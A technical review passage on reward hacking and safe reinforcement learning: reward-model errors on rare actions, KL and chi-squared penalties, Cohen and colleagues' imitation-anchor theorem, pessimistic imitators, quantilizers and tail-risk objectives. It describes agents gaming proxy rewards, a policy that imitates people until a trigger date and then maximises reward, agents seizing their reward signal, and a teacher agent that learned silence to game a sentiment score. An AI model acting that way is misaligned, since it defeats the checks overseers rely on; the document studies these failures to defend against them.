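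If the data give every state and action some probability, a small enough average error is always safe, because the error on any state-action pair is at most the average error divided by that pair's probability. But the largest safe average error shrinks in proportion to the lowest probability in the data. In the three-action example, a reward model that scores A and B correctly and C at just over 1 has an average error of about 0.011 on the base policy's choices, yet the policy that maximises it always chooses C. If C had a base probability of one in a million, an average error of about 0.000011 would be enough to cause the same failure.

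For any fixed error and regret, the data are unsafe if some bad policy keeps to states and actions that rarely appear in the data. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would almost never appear in the training data, so mistakenly giving it a high score would barely affect the average error. In some tasks no data distribution is safe. If there are 1,000 such styles of harmful answer, at least one must have a probability of 0.001 or less, whatever data the designers choose.

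The analysis also covers training with a penalty for leaving a reference policy. If every state and action appears in the data, and the best penalised policy under the true reward differs from the reference, then a small enough average error guarantees that the trained policy has a higher true return than the reference. This is because the best penalised policy incurs a penalty, so it must have a higher true return to make up for it. The negative result still holds, but how rare the bad behaviour has to be now depends on the penalty. For training from human feedback with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, some bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy.

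The three-action example shows why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses C half the time if C's score is about 7.5, which means an average error of 0.018. If C were a thousand times rarer, the score would have to be about 14.4, but the average error would be only 0.000024. Making C rarer raises the required score only logarithmically, but it reduces C's weight in the average proportionally. Comparisons between pairs of answers have the same weakness, since only about one pair in 500 from the base policy includes C in the original example.

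These theorems show that a bad reward model can fit the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. I think language models easily meet the condition on rare bad answers, because they have so many possible replies. How often reward models overrate those answers would have to be measured.

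### Estimating the correlation from a sample

Designers need the correlation r to set the penalty in the chi-squared theorem, and they can estimate r by running the base policy. To sample state-action pairs from the policy's occupancy measure, they can stop each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and keep the last pair. They then score each pair with both the proxy and the trusted reward, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores.

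This works well if the scores are roughly normal. With 1,000 pairs and a sample correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.91. It fails when the correlation depends on rare events. In the three-action example, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 draws from the base policy never include C. The table assumes that the other draws split evenly between A and B, and that the trusted reward is exact.

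| Times C appears in 1,000 draws | Probability | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.25 |

When C doesn't appear in the sample, the estimated correlation r is perfect, with no sign of uncertainty. The formula then sets the penalty weight to zero, and the policy that maximises the unpenalised proxy always chooses C. So in more than a third of samples, a designer who applied the theorem with the estimated r would get the worst possible policy.

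A more careful designer would allow for unseen actions. If an action is missing from 1,000 draws, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. An action with that probability and C's rewards would bring r down to 0.25. Without a limit on how wrong the rewards can be, no sample rules out an r near or below zero. Larger samples help slowly, since a 95% chance of seeing C at least once takes about 3,000 draws, or 3 million if C's probability is one in a million.

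Checking the behaviour that training on the proxy will produce is more efficient. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the proxy, asks people to compare its runs with runs of a reference policy, and learns a correction to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy reward was too high. It then trains a new policy on the corrected proxy and repeats. In the three-action example, the first comparison would reveal C, because the policy that maximises the proxy always chooses it. On benchmarks for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons to learn good policies. Runs collected this way can also improve the estimate of r if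 the designers reweight them to match the base policy's frequencies.

### A good imitation is a poor anchor

KL limits have a similar problem when the base policy only imitates a trusted one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The agent and the trusted policy can both be close to the imitation while the agent is infinitely far from the trusted policy.

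Their example uses only one action, such as deleting a database, which the trusted policy never takes and the imitation takes 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from the imitation is only 0.01. If the agent matches the imitation exactly, its KL divergence from the imitation is zero, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action the trusted policy never takes.

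The directions of the two comparisons cause the trouble. Imitation training minimises the divergence of the trusted policy from the imitation, averaged over the trusted policy's own behaviour. That heavily penalises an imitation that gives little probability to something the trusted policy does, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to things the trusted policy never does. The agent's penalty is an average over the agent's behaviour, and a short calculation shows what it leaves out:

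KL(agent, trusted) = KL(agent, imitation) + the agent's average of log(imitation probability / trusted probability)

The last term is large when the agent favours actions to which the imitation gives too much probability, and optimisation pushes the agent towards those actions when they earn high rewards. Suppose the trusted policy never deletes the database, but the imitation does so 1% of the time. That rate may be tolerable, but a KL limit of 2 from the imitation would let the agent raise it to 50%, whereas any finite KL limit from the trusted policy would rule out deletions.

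### Why more data may not help

More demonstrations should make the imitation more accurate, at least in familiar situations. Suppose an imitator has seen people decline an action n times and, by Laplace's rule of succession, gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2). After a million refusals, an agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the imitator of about 13.8 nats the first time. But demonstrations in familiar situations may not show what people would do in new ones.

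Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the model's program in bits, so simpler models start with more weight. After watching the demonstrator, it updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the models.

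Theorem 1 concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any target below the highest achievable expected reward, it shows that some policy beats the target at a limited KL cost from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life. The proof compares pairs of programs:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator, and build a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then acts to beat the target.
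2. The variant's program is longer by at most some number of bits, D. These bits describe E, the reward function, the target and a search procedure. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−D) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two models predict exactly the same actions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the variants together hold at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−D) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
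5. The log-ratio between the two is never more than D · log 2, so the KL cost is at most about 0.69D. (The paper's statement divides by log 2 instead, which is looser but still true.)

For instance, let E be the start of 2030. Data from before then fit "people behave this way" and "people behave this way until 2030, then maximise reward" equally well. The imitator assigns the second model a much lower probability because its program is longer, but that probability is still nonzero. An agent that imitates people until 2030 uses none of its KL budget before then.

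Larger datasets contain more events, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes harder to describe. The paper proves that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The number of bits needed to describe the target can also grow, but only roughly with the logarithm of the history's length. The KL divergence therefore grows very little as the data increase.

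If D were 1,000 bits, though, the total KL could be as high as 693 nats, far above the limits of 10 or 20 in the paper's experiment, and a tight limit on total KL might still exclude the policy. Averaged over a million actions, however, 693 nats is only 0.0007 per action. The result is therefore most worrying for limits on average KL, or for limits on total KL that grow with the length of the agent's life.

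The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. Real imitators are neural networks, which may not keep the credence that an ideal Bayesian would. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failures should cause concern about systems that come closer to it.

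### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Their experiment tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier judged the reply to be. Mixtral was also the base policy.

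The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with PPO. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

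The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. A long series of silent exchanges therefore added up to a high total. Silence was unlikely at first under the base policy, but after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them. The agents therefore used most of their budget in the first few turns and needed very little of it to continue. With a budget of 20, they also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation.

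GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts from the two kinds of agent and the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against budget 10 | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against budget 20 | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against budget 20 | Budget 10, 82.3% | Budget 10, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the average KL per token. The lower average did not make behaviour more normal, as the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 and rose with a budget of 20.

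With a KL of 10, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent was farther from the human data than from the base model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple. It does show that an agent can, with little KL divergence, push a language model into a simple pattern that the model then sustains.

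### An imitator that asks for help

One repair is to use an imitation that never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. The last term in the identity above then can't be positive, so a KL limit from the imitation is at least as strict as the same limit from the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator with this property, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

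This "pessimistic" imitator also keeps a weighted set of models of the demonstrator. At each step it ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

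Suppose two equally weighted models remain for the three-action example:

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent with a finite KL limit from the ordinary imitator can choose C often, but an agent with a finite KL limit from the pessimistic imitator can never choose C.

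The guarantee requires the correct model to be among those the imitator keeps. If the correct model has prior weight w, the imitator keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Designers therefore have to include the demonstrator's true policy among the candidates, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and estimate w to choose α. A smaller α is safer, but the imitator then keeps more models and requests help more often.

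The 2021 paper proves that these requests become rarer over time. The expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over all steps, is at most

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

This bound is finite but can be enormous. In the paper's toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It chooses among 531,441 models with α = 10⁻¹⁴, which makes the bound about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. So the method can do far better than its theorem guarantees, at least when the true model is among the candidates.

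An agent held to this imitator must be able to ask for help or decline to act, because there may be no complete policy within the KL limit. It also can't do anything that people would never do, even if it would be good. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to be capable of "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

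### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for a KL limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the 2024 paper, still calls the imitator a theoretical alternative. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* tested a different remedy, pessimism in the reward model.

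The closest tested method is probably the one in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025). It draws an output from one of several models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also give it high probability. It abstains after R failed attempts. However one defines unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where the designers choose s. With s = 1, accepted outputs occur in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives them, as in the pessimistic imitator.

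Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. With s = 2, the method never returned a picture containing a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, and with so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

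They warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for this to work on long texts. The pessimistic imitator would have the same problem. If its models left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, it would finish fewer than 1% of 500-token replies without asking for help.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit and instead make the agent pessimistic about new situations. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. In a new situation the agent can't rule out such a loss, so its expected reward drops. Whenever its expected reward is −1 or less, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. The necessary L doubles with each extra bit in that program. The agent also learns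 to do about as well as its best mentor or better at almost all times, while calling on mentors less and less often. But it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and it isn't computable. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed to test whether the balance between safety and performance can suit real tasks.

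## Why single runs can be poor when the average does not fall, and what would protect them

The guarantees so far concern true return, which is an average over runs, but a patient or user experiences a single run, such as one course of treatment or one answer. Even if the designers know the correlation exactly and can rely on the base policy, disasters can become more common while the average rises.

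### Three sources of bad runs

The most familiar reason a single run can be poor is chance. Both the policy's actions and the environment's responses may be random, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs.

Training is a second source of variation. Two training runs with the same settings start from different random weights and learn from different samples, so they can end with different policies. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) has separate measures for variation across training runs and variation across repeated runs of a finished policy.

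The third source is ignorance about the true reward. In the three-action example, Policy 2 loses 1.00 if C is worth −10 and gains 1.75 if C is worth 17.5. Both values are consistent with the proxy's correlation. Designers who thought them equally likely would expect a gain of 0.375, but the average over many runs would be either a loss of about 1.00 or a gain of about 1.75.

Repeating a policy therefore averages out only the first source. Retraining several times and discarding the failures can address the second, but retraining does little about the third because policies trained on the same proxy tend to exploit the same error. The Max-Min method addresses the third by maximizing performance under the worst compatible reward, but it still protects only an average over runs.

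### Policy 3, run by run

Policy 3 isolates the first source. The chi-squared theorem guarantees that its true return is higher than the base policy's, and it is.

| | Base policy | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.489 | 0.549 |
| Median run | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of a run | 0.60 | 2.18 |
| Chance of −10 on one run | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Chance of at least one −10 in twenty runs | 2% | 57% |

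Policy 3 never gives the unhelpful refusal, so its typical run is better than the base policy's. On average, that improvement slightly outweighs the harm from 41 times as many disasters. Someone who tried Policy 3 twenty times would have a 43% chance of seeing no disaster, and in that case would probably conclude that it was much better than the base policy.

A guarantee about the average gives single runs some protection. No outcome in this example is worth more than 1, so a policy that gets −10 on a fraction p of its runs has an average true return of at most 1 − 11p. If that average is at least the base policy's 0.489, p can't exceed about 4.6%. If the worst outcome were worth −1,000, p couldn't exceed about 0.05%. The protection is therefore strongest against the worst disasters, as long as their true reward is that low and the maximum true reward is known.

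### Equal occupancy, unequal spread

For a single decision, the occupancy measure gives the probability of every outcome, so designers can read the chance of a disaster directly from it. In longer tasks they can't, because occupancy doesn't record which visits belong to the same run.

Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between two actions, one worth +1 and the other −1, and its choices have no other effect. One policy flips a fair coin before each choice. Another flips a fair coin once and takes the resulting action all 100 times. Both take each action half the time at every step, on average over runs, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same average total, zero. But the standard deviation of the total is 10 for the first policy and 100 for the second. The chance of a total of −50 or worse is less than one in a million for the first policy and one half for the second.

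Every penalty on the distance between occupancy measures, including the chi-squared penalty, is zero here. The same ambiguity arises in the glucose task. A controller that keeps glucose at dangerous levels 1% of the time might do so briefly for every patient, or permanently for one patient in a hundred.

Occupancy measures also understate brief disasters. Suppose runs last 10,000 steps and a disaster takes up one of them. It happens in one run in 1,000 under the base policy and in every run under the new policy. Its share of all steps rises from one in ten million to one in 10,000, which adds only about 0.1 to the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions over whole runs would be at least 999.

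Both problems disappear if the state records the whole history of the run. The repeated coin flip visits only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible final states, while independent flips visit all of them equally often, so the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' runs is about 6 × 10²⁹. For a language model writing a single reply, the state is already the history. In a simulator with continuous states, almost every history would be unique, so it would be very hard for a discriminator to estimate how common each one is. An easier option is to add a flag to the state that switches on when a particular disaster happens and stays on, but then the designers have to know which disasters to flag.

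### Differences between training runs

Laidlaw and colleagues report the median and standard deviation of the true return across five random seeds. Each seed's true return is an average over one policy's runs, so the standard deviation measures only how much the trained policies differ.

In the traffic task, a KL penalty on state occupancy gave a median of −1.34 thousand, better than the base policy's −2.28 thousand, but the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand. The paper's appendix gives the same median with a standard deviation of 25.3 thousand. The ratio between the two standard deviations is what we would expect if one calculation divided by the number of seeds and the other by one less.

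A spread that large around such a good median means at least one of the five policies performed extremely badly. The figures would fit four policies near −1.3 thousand and one near −58 thousand, which is about what training with no penalty produced. The mean of those five returns would be about −12.7 thousand, more than five times as bad as the base policy. Two policies near −47 thousand would also fit.

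A penalty two and a half times as large gave a median of −1.47 thousand with a standard deviation of only 0.2 thousand. The median was slightly worse, but training was far more reliable. Someone choosing the penalty weight by median alone would miss this benefit.

The same pattern also appears in their language model results, where KL and chi-squared had similar median win rates, but the five KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one run hacked the reward. The chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%. Chi-squared was less stable in the traffic task, where a penalty on states and actions at half the best weight had a median of −1.35 thousand and a standard deviation of 30.3 thousand.

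Some common measures of spread would also miss such a failure. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures consistency between training runs by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With four policies near −1.3 thousand and one near −58 thousand, this range would be close to zero, because the failed run doesn't affect the usual calculation.

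This source of bad outcomes is probably the easiest to control, because designers normally deploy one policy and can examine it first. The chi-squared theorem applies to each trained policy separately. If designers can estimate the divergence well, they can compute the bound for each seed and deploy only a policy whose bound is acceptable.

### What each distance implies for a rare event

A policy that has passed such a check can still have bad runs. Limiting its distance from the base policy can cap how much more likely an event, such as a bad run, becomes, and this requires no knowledge of the true reward.

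Total variation gives the simplest cap, since an event's probability can exceed its probability under the base policy by at most the distance. But an agent with a limit of c can still do anything on about a fraction c of its runs. If at the start of each run it follows any plan with probability c and the base policy otherwise, the total variation distance will be at most c.

Cohen and colleagues prove that optimisation pushes the agent towards this kind of behaviour. The policy with the highest proxy return within a total variation limit makes an action more likely than the base policy does only if that action is optimal for the proxy. If it gave extra probability to any other action, shifting a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the proxy return without increasing the distance, so the policy couldn't have been the best one.

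The result holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the three-action example, a limit of 0.1 produces Policy 2, which moves a tenth of the probability from A to C. A limit of 0.01 would move a hundredth. The agent could also take actions that the base policy never takes, which a finite KL or chi-squared limit would rule out.

The chi-squared cap takes one step to derive. The change in an event's probability is the sum of p − q over the outcomes in the event, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies as it did in the correlation theorem. For an event with base probability p,

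new probability ≤ p + √( χ² · p(1 − p) )

Policy 3 has a chi-squared divergence of 2.52, so the probability of C is at most 0.001 + √(2.52 × 0.001 × 0.999), or 5.1%. The actual probability is 4.1%.

KL also gives a cap, because grouping outcomes into "the event" and "everything else" can't increase the divergence. The largest ratio between new and base probability for any action gives the strongest of the four caps. The table shows what each of Policy 3's distances implies for C and for another event with a base probability of one in a million.

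| Policy 3's distance from the base policy | Cap if the base probability is 0.1% | Cap if it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.5 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| KL, 0.78 | 18% | 7.6% |
| Chi-squared, 2.52 | 5.1% | 0.16% |
| Largest probability ratio, 41 | 4.1% | 0.004% |

In longer tasks, these caps apply to events in a run only if the distance compares whole runs.

A chi-squared limit can protect single runs, but it may have to be very tight. To keep the chance of C at or below 0.2%, the designers would need a limit of about 0.001, and the proxy return could then rise by at most 0.016. Capping the ratio at 2 gives the same protection and allows a proxy gain of 0.504.

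### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, uses such a ratio cap. It chooses at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's behaviour, ranked by proxy reward, instead of choosing the action with the highest proxy reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal definition, in which each action in the top fraction gets its base probability divided by q, an action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, and all others get zero.

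In the three-action example with q = 0.5, the top half of the base policy's behaviour consists of C with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.499. Dividing these probabilities by 0.5 gives the policy (0, 0.998, 0.002). Its true return is 0.978, a gain of 0.489, and its chance of a disaster is 0.2% per run. Over twenty runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.9%, compared with 57% for Policy 3.

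The guarantee for single runs follows from the definition. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so no event does either, whatever the true reward is and however bad the proxy is.

Taylor's guarantee about the average assumes that the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one.

1. Write the true reward as the proxy reward minus a hidden cost, which is zero or more for every action.
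2. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost.
3. Each of those probabilities is at most 1/q times the base probability, and no cost is negative. The sum is therefore at most k/q, where k is the base policy's expected hidden cost.

Hence

true return ≥ proxy return − k/q

In the example, only C has a hidden cost, which is 15, so k is 0.015. The quantilizer's proxy return is 1.008, and the guarantee is 1.008 − 0.030 = 0.978, which equals the quantilizer's true return.

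Taylor also proved that no other method can give a better guarantee from the same information. The designers know only the average hidden cost, so all of it might fall on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the expected cost could be as high as k/q. Among all policies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest proxy return, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. A policy that sometimes takes an action the base policy never takes has no guarantee, because that action could have any hidden cost without affecting k.

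Best-of-n selection also caps the ratio. It can return a particular answer only if that answer is among the n draws, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But it gains less true return than a quantilizer with the same cap. In the example, best-of-2 has about the same 0.2% chance of a disaster as the 0.5-quantilizer, but it refuses a quarter of the time and has a true return of only 0.73. A KL penalty also caps the ratio when the proxy is bounded, but the cap is loose if the penalty is weak.

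### Costs and objections

The designers have to choose q, and a bad choice removes the benefit.

| q | Probability of C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.1% | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.008 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 5.00 | −10.00 |

When q is below about 2.2%, the quantilizer does worse than the base policy. The proxy return keeps rising as q shrinks, so it can't be used to detect this. Choosing q by the formula requires an estimate of k, which depends on rare costs that a sample can easily miss.

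The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey shows that if the proxy may underrate an action by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1) · c. For c = 1, that is 1 point at q = 0.5 and 9 points at q = 0.1. It weakens because hidden benefits in some of the base policy's actions might offset larger hidden costs in others, leaving k unchanged. If there is no limit on how far the proxy may underrate or overrate an action, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If only the hidden losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base policy or maximising the proxy completely, never from anything in between.

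Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Probability ratios multiply across decisions, so an agent that quantilizes each of twenty decisions separately with q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If the harm comes only from the whole sequence, such as a series of trades that together crash a market, the cap on each decision gives almost no protection. To limit the whole sequence, the agent would have to generate whole runs and choose among them. That is feasible for a text or a plan, but an agent can't try a hundred runs in the real world and keep one.

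Another objection is that a quantilizer might build a maximiser, since that could be a very effective way to score well. The ratio cap also limits how often this happens. If the base policy would build a maximiser in one run in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so in at most one run in 100,000. But the protection depends entirely on how rarely the base policy does such things, and a base policy that has only learned to imitate people may do them more often than people do.

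*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to the model that supplies the base policy, because the more powerful a quantilizer is, the more dangerous it is. It also objects that quantilizing takes a lot of computation, since finding one output in the top fraction q requires roughly 1/q samples.

The first argument is too strong as a general claim. In the three-action example, doubling the probability of B captures almost all the available benefit, while the chance of disaster rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. But the argument holds for tasks where good behaviour is as rare as bad behaviour. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs q of about one in a million, and the cap then allows equally rare harms to become certain. The quantilizer would also need about a million samples for each answer.

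### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments, using recorded human play and a flawed proxy reward in each. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line quickly earned reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward.

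In all three environments, quantilizers had a higher true return than a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the proxy. For the one-legged robot, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation of all of them, but larger fractions made little difference. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

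Taylor's guarantee applied to only one of the three, pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would work best. One reason is that a network trained on selected demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer. Pinball had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to states with corrupted rewards. Their agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward meets some threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If 1,000 states score at least 0.8 and at most 10 of them are corrupt, the average true reward of the chosen state is at least 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, whereas a maximiser might choose a corrupt state with zero true reward. In longer tasks the agent also has to travel between good states, which lowers the reward it can collect. They guess that in the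 boat race described earlier, a quantilizer would give up only about 20% of the observed reward in exchange for a large choice of winning strategies. It would give up much more where tampering with the reward yields far more observed reward than normal behaviour.

### Penalising variance

Other methods try to reduce the spread of returns directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute Policy Optimization*, start from the observation that TRPO's theorem covers only the expected return. They maximise

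J − kV

where J is the policy's return, V is the variance of the return over its runs, and k sets how heavily to penalise variance. A version of Chebyshev's inequality shows why this relates to single runs. For any policy, the chance that a run earns at least J − kV is at least 1 − 1/(1 + k²V).

The main theorem extends the trust-region argument to the objective J − kV. It replaces J with a lower bound and V with an upper bound, both of which designers can estimate from the current policy's data. Both bounds are exact at the current policy, so maximising the lower bound minus k times the upper bound at each update ensures that J − kV never falls.

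This covers chance within a fixed policy, but it does not guarantee that bad runs become rarer. For 95% confidence, the inequality sets the limit 4.4 standard deviations below the average, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution, so the limit can rise even as bad runs become more likely. The paper's confidence level also depends on the smallest variance of any policy, which the paper assumes is above zero. In the three-action example, a policy that always chooses A has no variance, so the stated confidence would be zero.

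The theorem also does not rule out a fall in the average return. With k = 2, the base policy in the example scores 0.489 − 0.720 = −0.231, while always choosing A scores 0. An update from the base policy to always choosing A would satisfy the theorem but lower the true return by 0.489.

In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the theoretical penalties with a trust region, tune some of the constants, and use averages instead of maxima, much as TRPO does. Their method performed better than standard policy-gradient methods on simulated robots and Atari games, both on average and in the worst case, but the exact guarantee doesn't apply to it.

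### Tail-risk objectives

Variance penalises unusually good runs as well as bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures only the bad ones. At level 5%, it is the average return of the worst 5% of runs. Estimating it requires the distribution of returns, but ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only their average. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) train an agent to model that distribution in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Zhao and colleagues point out that modelling the distribution doesn't in itself guarantee anything about the worst runs.

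*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a related approach. It limits a quantile of a run's total cost, which is the same as limiting the chance that the cost exceeds some threshold. This corresponds to the promise that a bad run is unlikely, but it ignores how bad the bad runs are. A 5% limit would allow Policy 3's 4.1% chance of C whether C was worth −10 or −10,000, while CVaR would distinguish the two cases.

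The protection CVaR gives depends on what designers apply it to. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* applies it to repeated runs of each finished policy, which measures the first source of bad outcomes. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) applies it to drops in performance during a single training run, which matters if the agent is in use while it learns. CVaR would measure the second source if it were applied to the final returns of many training runs.

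It also matters whether the designers use the true reward or the proxy. The next table gives the average of the worst 5% of runs under each.

| | Chance of C | Worst 5%, true reward | Worst 5%, proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.1% | 0.78 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 10.1% | −10.00 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 4.1% | −8.02 | 1 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.2% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Always C | 100% | −10.00 | 5 |

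CVaR correctly ranks Policy 3 far below the base policy when it is computed with the true reward, but when it is computed with the proxy, the best possible policy is always to choose C, because that earns 5 on every run. The variance penalty fails in the same way. Always choosing C has the highest proxy return and no variance, so it maximises J − kV for every k. An agent that is cautious about a proxy avoids runs with low proxy scores, so it does not avoid a disaster that the proxy overrates.

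CVaR also gives a guarantee for quantilizers that holds for any proxy, even one designed to mislead them. Under a ratio cap of 1/q, a policy's true return is lowest when it gives as much probability as possible to the base policy's worst outcomes. That lowest return is the average of the base policy's worst fraction q of runs. In the example, a 0.5-quantilizer therefore has a true return of at least −0.02. This is below the base policy's 0.489, so the guarantee limits the damage but does not promise an improvement.

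### High-confidence policy improvement

"Safe policy improvement" usually concerns the average, not single runs. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes it as ensuring that a new policy is not substantially worse than the one before. The classical methods learn from a fixed set of past data and assume a small number of states, all well covered by the data. Their "high confidence" refers to the randomness of the data, so at 95% confidence, the chance that an unlucky dataset leads to a worse policy is at most 5%.

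Policy 3 could pass such a test because its average is higher. Rare disasters make the average hard to estimate, so showing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 3,800 runs of each policy, given the true reward for every run. By then the testers would have seen more than 150 disasters, and their data would be more than enough to show that disasters had become far more common. The policy would still pass a test on the average.

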